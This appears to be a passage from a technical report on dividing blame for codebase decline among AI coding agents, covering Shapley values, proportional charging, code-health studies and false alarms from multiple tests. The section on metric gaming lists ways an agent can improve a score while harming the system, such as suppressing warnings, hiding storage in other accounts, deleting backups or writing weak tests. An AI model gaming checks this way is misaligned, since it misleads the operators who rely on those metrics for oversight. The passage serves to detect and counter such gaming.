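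*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* is more favourable to the Shapley value. It finds that the Shapley value gives potential injurers the best incentives to take care, essentially because together they compensate the victim in full and each considers the others' choices when deciding how careful to be. Software agents usually pay no compensation, so the result may not apply to them.

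When records are missing, a best guess can blame an agent too much. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose giving each agent the lowest share consistent with the evidence. If gaps in the provenance record mean that A's Shapley value could be anywhere from 250 to 350, the operator assigns A 250. This protects agents from unfair blame but leaves more of the decline unassigned.

A later paper, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022), dealt with single outcomes, such as losing a particular game. It found that under one common definition, an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by being more persistently harmful. If the agent would have repeated a bad action after missing the first chance, preventing the outcome takes two changes instead of one, and the agent's degree falls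 from 1 to 1/2. The paper's revised definition keeps it at 1. In simulated card games, correcting two other flaws in standard definitions of a cause also changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The maximum combined change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

None of these shares shows how one agent's decision led to the harm. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits a decision's effect into the part that passes through later decisions and the part that passes through the state of the world. In a simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant unsuccessfully treated a patient with sepsis. Overriding the AI at one step would have given an 82% chance of success. Of that effect, 45.6% came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% from the change in the patient's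 condition. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. It could also separate the complexity in A's data format from the extra code that the format led B to write. However, it needs a causal model of the system, and different models can fit the same history.

### Whether the share belongs to the agent or to people

The operator can also be given a share of the outage, because the disk would not have filled if the operator had set a rule to delete old logs. Counting the operator as an eleventh party gives the operator a Shapley value of 4/11, or 36% of the outage, and each agent 6.4%. Under leave-one-out, the operator's share is 100%.

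If the calculation also includes a reviewer who approved the logging settings and could have rejected them, the operator and the reviewer get 29% each, and the ten agents' combined share falls from 64% to 42%, although the agents did nothing differently. Anyone who can choose the parties can therefore reduce an agent's share by adding more of them, so the operator should settle the list before calculating.

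In American injury law, guidance on combining causation with fault apportions damage first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016) show in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that this two-step process corresponds to a weighted Shapley value, with weights that depend on a judgement about conduct. In the opening example, A and B each keep the 100 points they caused alone, and the weights apply only to the 400 joint points. If A ignored a written design rule and B broke none, weights of 3 to 1 would give A 400 points, B 200 and C 200. Dehez and Ferey (2024) show in *How to Share Joint Liability* that weighted values of this kind produce divisions to which no group of the parties could object.

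There is a strong case for attributing an agent's share of the decline to the person who instructed it if other agents would have done similar damage under the same instruction. Replaying the task with a different instruction, and then with a different agent, can test this. For example, the person is responsible for duplicated code if they told the agent to finish by noon and ignore duplication, but the agent is at fault if it duplicated code despite a rule against it.

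Reviewers deserve less blame for gradual decline than for a single bad change. A reviewer who approves a pull request that adds 5 points of complexity has probably made a reasonable decision, even if 800 similar pull requests follow. Usually only the operator can see the total complexity and set a limit, so the operator should be held responsible for most of the harm caused by a missing limit or clean-up rule.

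It helps to record each agent's share of the decline separately from who is responsible for it. An agent can't pay for damage or be held accountable for it, so its share is useful mainly for deciding what to repair or replace. Responsibility can stay entirely with people, as it does under the Linux kernel's rules, so that assigning 300 points to agent A does not reduce the responsibility of whoever deployed it.

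### Charging in proportion when replays are impossible

When the operator can't replay the work, the simplest alternative is to charge each agent in proportion to some measure of its activity:

shareᵢ = total × wᵢ / Σw,

where wᵢ might be the agent's merged tasks, lines of code or gigabytes written. The shares add up, anyone can check them, and nobody has to guess what would otherwise have happened.

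Cloud services already divide shared energy use and emissions this way. *FaasMeter* (2024), which measures the energy used by small programs on shared servers, treats the Shapley value as the ideal but finds exact values impractical in a live system. It divides idle power evenly among the programs, and divides the energy used to manage them according to how often each one runs. Google's method in *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024) allocates the emissions of smaller shared services according to each user's net cost. According to the paper, allocating by cost is usually less desirable than allocating by resources used, and the method limits the error by treating each service separately.

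Dividing a decline in proportion to activity is unfair when the harm agents cause isn't proportional to their activity. Suppose A and B each wrote 2,000 lines in the opening example and C wrote 6,000. Dividing by lines assigns 160 points each to A and B and 480 to C, more than twice the 200 that C adds in every combination. C is blamed for the bad fit between A's format and B's code because it wrote the most lines.

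Dividing blame by gigabytes can also be too lenient on a large agent. If one agent tries to write 60 GB to the 100 GB disk and nine others try to write 10 GB each, the nine could not have filled it on their own. Dividing by gigabytes assigns the large agent 40% of the blame for the outage, while its Shapley value is 60%.

The error can be large in practice. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) compared three established ways of allocating carbon emissions with exact Shapley values on a small test grid. The three methods' results differed from the Shapley values by 70% to 83% of the size of the Shapley allocation. By the same measure, charging by lines in the opening example is off by 73%. Part of the gap on the grid arises because two of the three methods assign all emissions to electricity users and none to generators.

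An operator can reduce the unfairness by first charging each agent for what the records clearly tie to it, such as its own unused servers, and dividing only the remainder in proportion. The operator should label the result with the method used to calculate it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how to assign credit when training language models, recommends calling such figures proxy estimates unless someone has checked them against real reruns. An operator can reasonably use a proportional charge of 160 points to divide a clean-up budget, but not as evidence that replacing the agent would save 160 points.

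## Whether the metrics predict real costs, and how agents can game them

Dividing a decline among agents is only worthwhile if the metric used to measure it tracks real costs to the operator. There is long-standing and fairly good evidence that degraded code costs more to change, but much weaker evidence that a particular index identifies the costly code.

In *Does Code Decay?*, Eick, Graves and colleagues (2001) studied more than fifteen years of changes to the software of a telephone switching system, the work of over 10,000 developers. They called code decayed if it was harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it took and the quality of the result. Over the years, individual changes spread across more of the system, and its modular structure broke down. Large, recent changes explained where faults occurred. They called their evidence "mixed but on the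 whole persuasive".

None of these signs is a complexity score. Eick and colleagues pointed out that standard metrics measure how complex code is, but decay depends on how much of that complexity the code's job doesn't require. A tax calculator with 60 branches, for example, may need all 60. Graves, Karr and colleagues found in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* that measures based on a system's change history generally predicted faults better than measures of the code itself.

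### Code health and failed edits

Some of the best evidence for an index comes from Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*. They tested CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates from patterns such as deep nesting and duplicated logic. Scores of 9 or more count as healthy. They asked AI models to refactor short Python programs from programming contests, improving the design without changing the behaviour. Each program came with tests, so a failed test showed that the model had broken something. The first five models in the table refactored 5,000 programs each. Sonnet 4.5, alone and inside Claude Code, refactored 1,000.

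| Model | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% (n.s.) |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% (n.s.) |

Borg and Tornhill work at CodeScene, which sells the metric, and Tornhill founded the company. CodeScene (2026) claims in a press release that AI assistants raise the risk of defects by at least 30% in unhealthy code. In the table, the increase ranges from 17% to 45% for the five smaller models and is below 30% for two of them. The increase is not statistically significant for the two strongest set-ups, although a moderate effect might not show up in their smaller samples.

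Even where the effect is clear, the score is little help in judging any single edit. Borg and colleagues trained simple models to predict which refactorings would fail, using CodeHealth, program length and how poorly the AI model predicted the code. The simple models' AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than chance. An operator could use CodeHealth to decide where to review agents' work more closely, but not to conclude that a particular edit is faulty.

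### How far complexity restates size

Longer code usually has more branches, so its total complexity is higher. Suppose one file has 300 lines and 60 independent paths, and another has 1,500 lines and 300 paths. If changes to the second file take longer, both its complexity and its line count predict this. An index is useful only if it predicts how much work changes take among pieces of code of similar size.

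Borg and colleagues used only programs of 60 to 120 lines, so length can't explain much of the difference in break rates. They also report that CodeHealth predicted failures much better than length did, but that comparison is less informative because length varied too little to predict much.

File size matters more in larger and more realistic code. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents review and fix 465 pull requests written by agents, and repeated this with three models. Each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, the units of text that AI providers bill for. At that rate, a typical healthy pull request, with a score of 9.7, would use 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one, with a score of 2.8. The number of lines changed did not explain this association,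 but the association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for file size.

They interpret this as mediation, meaning that unhealthy code costs more because it comes in large files. But agents that read whole files cost more to run on long ones whatever their structure, and an observational study can't separate the two explanations. If file length drives the cost regardless of structure, CodeHealth adds little to a line count as a predictor of review cost.

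*Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) also suggests that models use more tokens on unhealthy code, in this case when writing tests for contest programs. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues report that the association remained after they adjusted for length in Java and C++ but largely disappeared in Python. An operator can run a similar check by using past changes to predict cost from file size alone, then from file size and the index together. If including the index doesn't improve predictions for later changes, it adds little information beyond file size.

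### Agents that build on agents' code

A more direct measure is whether the next change succeeds, which is how *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines maintainability. Two studies compare the success of changes to agents' code with the success of changes to people's code.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* introduces CodeThread, a method for turning existing benchmark tasks into pairs of dependent tasks. The researchers removed the contents of selected functions from a repository and asked an agent to restore them. They kept only versions that passed all the existing tests and had not already solved the next task. An agent then attempted the next task twice, once from the restored code and once from the original human code.

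They used 1,377 tasks in ten languages and tested four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring. Some comparisons used very few tasks. On one benchmark, GPT-5's 12.5-point drop is a difference of two tasks out of 16.

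The researchers examined 405 cases in which an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. Differences in the inherited code's cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and length did not predict which version would fail. But failure on the agent's version was more likely if that version had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, with an odds ratio of 1.83. For instance, it might return an empty value where the human code raised an error.

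This is good evidence that the usual metrics miss something, but it does not show that complexity is harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of cyclomatic complexity is 0.53 to 1.61, so the effect could still be sizeable. The changes in error handling don't explain much of the gap either, since another AI model judged them to be directly connected to the failing test in only about a fifth of the failures on agents' code.

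Pan and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-Maintain, uses sequences of three real maintenance tasks. They ran the second and third tasks twice, once on code containing the developers' earlier changes and once on code containing the agent's own. The study covers 100 sequences from 50 Python repositories and five coding systems with two models each, giving 1,996 paired runs.

| Starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, on developers' code | All tests pass, on agent's own code |
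| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests, next task not yet solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The second row partly follows from the definition, since an agent that inherits a failing test can't pass them all without repairing it. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often in those cases. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave is mainly failing tests rather than harder-to-maintain code.

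Failing tests are clearly a large part of the problem, but the conclusion is slightly overstated. Many of the failures came from unfinished work, not damage to working features. In 28% of the cases with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. Sorting by test results can also hide the effects of bad structure. If a poor design in the first task makes the agent fail the second, the third task counts as starting from failing tests.

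One of their examples shows how code can pass its tests and still cause failures later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developer had defined the missing names once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the calls the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next, but 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version when later code relied on the shared names.

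The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When the inherited code in SWE-Maintain passed its earlier tests, agents judged on the new task alone succeeded 1.1 percentage points less often than on developers' code, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +1.6. The interval extends to a loss only slightly smaller than CodeThread's average for bug fixes. CodeThread's second task also always depends on the code the agent rewrote, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain were independent of the earlier ones. Both studies found that structural measures did not predict which inherited code would make an agent fail, although Pan and colleagues had only 36 such failures to analyse.

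### Developers who inherit AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI*, the two-phase trial from late 2024, addressed the same question for humans. In the first phase, 76 developers added the first feature to a Java web application, and in the second, 75 others extended their code without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Average CodeHealth at the end was almost equal, at 8.49 and 8.44.

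The experiment gives no sign that AI-assisted code is harder to extend, but it could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. It also predates widespread use of autonomous agents. The participants chose what to accept from their AI assistants, and each codebase went through only two rounds of changes.

A quality index can miss the work of maintaining a large amount of code. One developer, who relied on AI as much as possible, added 10,788 lines without any extra features, compared with a median of 123 lines in the AI group. About 90% of the lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. The submission had the second-highest CodeHealth in the first round. Each file may have been easy to read, but there was far more code to maintain.

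### What to record beside the indices

The definition used by Eick and colleagues suggests recording, alongside structural indices, whether changes break things, how long the changes take, and how much work goes into repair.

The operator can measure the first by keeping the tests from every earlier task and running them after each change. An agent's record should show how often its changes pass their own tests and how often they also leave all earlier tests passing. Failures that existed before the agent started should be recorded separately.

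Time per change is easy to misread because it often leaves out failed attempts. In SWE-Maintain, when agents succeeded on both versions of the code, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own version. The main difference was in how often they failed. Suppose an operator gives the same agent ten standard tasks in January and in June, and each attempt takes 30 minutes. If nine attempts succeed in January and six in June, the average length of a successful attempt is 30 minutes in both months. Dividing the total time for all ten attempts by the number of successes shows the agent's decline, because the result rises from 33 minutes to 50.

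Clean-up cost includes the hours people spend repairing an agent's work and the price of having other agents repair it. The operator should record which earlier change each repair addresses. Including clean-up cost can reverse a ranking based on added complexity. An agent that adds 300 points of complexity and needs two hours of repairs a month may be a better choice than one that adds 80 points and needs fifteen hours.

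These measurements arrive late because the next change to the same code may be months away, whereas a structural index is available as soon as an agent commits a change. The index can serve as an early warning if the operator periodically checks whether the files it flagged were in fact harder to change.

### Metrics as feedback to agents

Many operators also show the metrics to the agents so that the agents can correct their own work. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes one developer's use of such checks, which it calls sensors. Some ran while the agent worked, including the type checker, the code checker and the tests, and most of these ran again after each change was merged. Slower reviews looked for problems that build up over time. The developer rewrote some error messages to explain how to fix the problem and when an exception was acceptable.

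Simple rules worked well. The agent a handful of times broke the rules on which folders could import from which, then corrected itself after reading the error message. Raw data on how files depended on one another was less useful. An AI model that analysed this data criticised two central files that the developer had deliberately designed that way. When the model reviewed the code itself, it found real problems, such as three nearly identical files for handling requests. A second run found an issue that the first had missed.

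This is one developer's experience with one application, so it doesn't show how much sensors reduce degradation in general. The developer worried that too much feedback could push an agent into needless rewrites, and that passing the checks could create a false sense of security.

For attribution, sensors count as part of the agent. They also keep some faults out of the commit history, because the agent can fix a flagged fault before committing. Logging how often each sensor fires would show whether an agent writes clean code at first or needs many corrections.

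A metric is weaker evidence of agents' quality when the agents receive it as feedback. According to a CodeScene press release, code health at the travel company loveholidays declined after the company began using agents, then recovered once the agents received checks based on CodeHealth. The checks may have improved the code, but the score would also have recovered if the agents had only learned to satisfy it. A fall in regressions or repair time would be better evidence of improvement.

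### How a metric can improve while the system gets worse

An agent can game a metric without intending to cheat, by making a change that improves the number but not the system. None of these studies measured how often this happens, and several of the examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What the agent does | Metric that improves | Harm | Check that could reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
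| Splits a function at arbitrary points | Structural erosion | Readers must follow the logic through more places | Functions edited per change |
| Suppresses a warning or raises a limit | Warning count | The rule no longer catches faults | Number of suppressions and raised limits |
| Opens old files every week | Days since last use | Stale files look active | Use by anyone other than that agent |
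| Moves files to an excluded folder or another account | Storage in the measured area | The cost continues out of sight | Total bill across all accounts |
| Deletes old backups | Storage growth | Lost data may be unrecoverable | Test restores and a list of required backups |
| Writes tests that check very little | Test coverage | Later faults go unnoticed | Mutation testing |

The developer in the sensors article saw a version of the first problem. Limits on file and function length led to some useful tidying, but they also moved complexity from inside the functions to the connections between them, producing chains of ever smaller interface components that passed long lists of values to one another.

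The same application also has a real example of the last row. One file had 100% statement coverage, but mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to the code and checks whether any test fails, found 13 changes that no test caught. A broad test ran every line without checking most of the results.

Instructions can have a similar effect. In SlopCodeBench, the anti-slop prompt lowered both GPT 5.5's erosion and its share of stages passing every test.

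### Countermeasures and their limits

The operator can hide some metrics from the agents. For example, agents might receive warnings about long functions while the operator privately tracks duplication and the number of files each change touches. If the visible metric improves and the hidden ones get worse, gaming is a likely explanation. This stops working if agents learn what the hidden metrics are, which may happen if an agent finds the settings in the repository or the operator adds an instruction each time a metric worsens. The operator also needs evidence that each hidden metric tracks cost.

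Audits catch problems that no metric covers. If an agent games 2% of its changes, a reviewer who reads 50 chosen at random has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of seeing at least one gamed change. Raising the chance to 95% takes 149 changes, and reviewers may not recognise every case. Starting with suppressed warnings and raised limits takes less effort, and the sensors article recommends it. But a sample of suspicious changes can't show how common gaming is overall, so the operator also needs to have some random changes reviewed.

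Paired measures combine each metric with another that should get worse if an agent games the first. In the refactoring experiment, judging by CodeHealth alone would favour the model that broke more of the unhealthy programs. On those programs, gpt-oss-20b raised CodeHealth in 82% of the refactorings that passed their tests, compared with 47% for Qwen3-Coder, but it broke 47% of the programs, compared with 28% for Qwen3-Coder.

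An agent can still game a pair of metrics if it controls both, for instance by weakening the tests as well as the code. Keeping some tests where the agent can't edit them reduces that risk. Legitimate work can also score badly on a pair, since a good redesign may touch many files and temporarily increase the number of warnings.

### False accusations from many tests

Each extra metric adds another chance of wrongly blaming an agent. Suppose an operator compares each of ten agents with the average on six metrics, using the usual 5% significance threshold. If all the agents are equally good, the 60 tests will produce three false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%. Repeating the comparison every month would produce about 36 false alarms a year.

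Metrics of the same code are rarely independent. An agent that happened to get one large, awkward task may score badly on length, complexity and warnings at once, and those three scores are then only one piece of evidence against it.

The Holm correction, which Borg and colleagues used, limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. For 60 tests, the operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/60, the second with 0.05/59, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. If the two smallest are 0.0005 and 0.0009, the first passes because it is below 0.00083. The second is just above its limit of 0.00085, so the operator flags only one result.

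Such a strict rule will miss some agents that cause harm. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × q/60, where q is the share the operator will accept. With q at 10%, the limit for the third-smallest p-value is 0.005, so the method flags all three results.

Pan and colleagues faced the same problem when they related six properties of earlier changes to later success and effort. Four of their 24 intervals excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about one. Three of the four concerned whether the earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed. That makes this result the most credible, although two of the three intervals were for closely related measures of effort. Pan and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory.

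Picking out the worst agent creates a related error, even without a significance test. If 20 agents are equally good and each one's score has a standard error of 10 points, the worst will appear about 19 points worse than average. Its score will probably be much better next month even if the operator changes nothing, so the operator may wrongly credit a new prompt or model for the improvement.

The best protection against false alarms is to retest a flagged agent on new tasks, using one metric chosen in advance. An agent that is as good as the others then has only a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged again. Since examining an agent takes little effort, the operator can use a lenient threshold to decide which ones to examine, and wait for the second test before replacing any.
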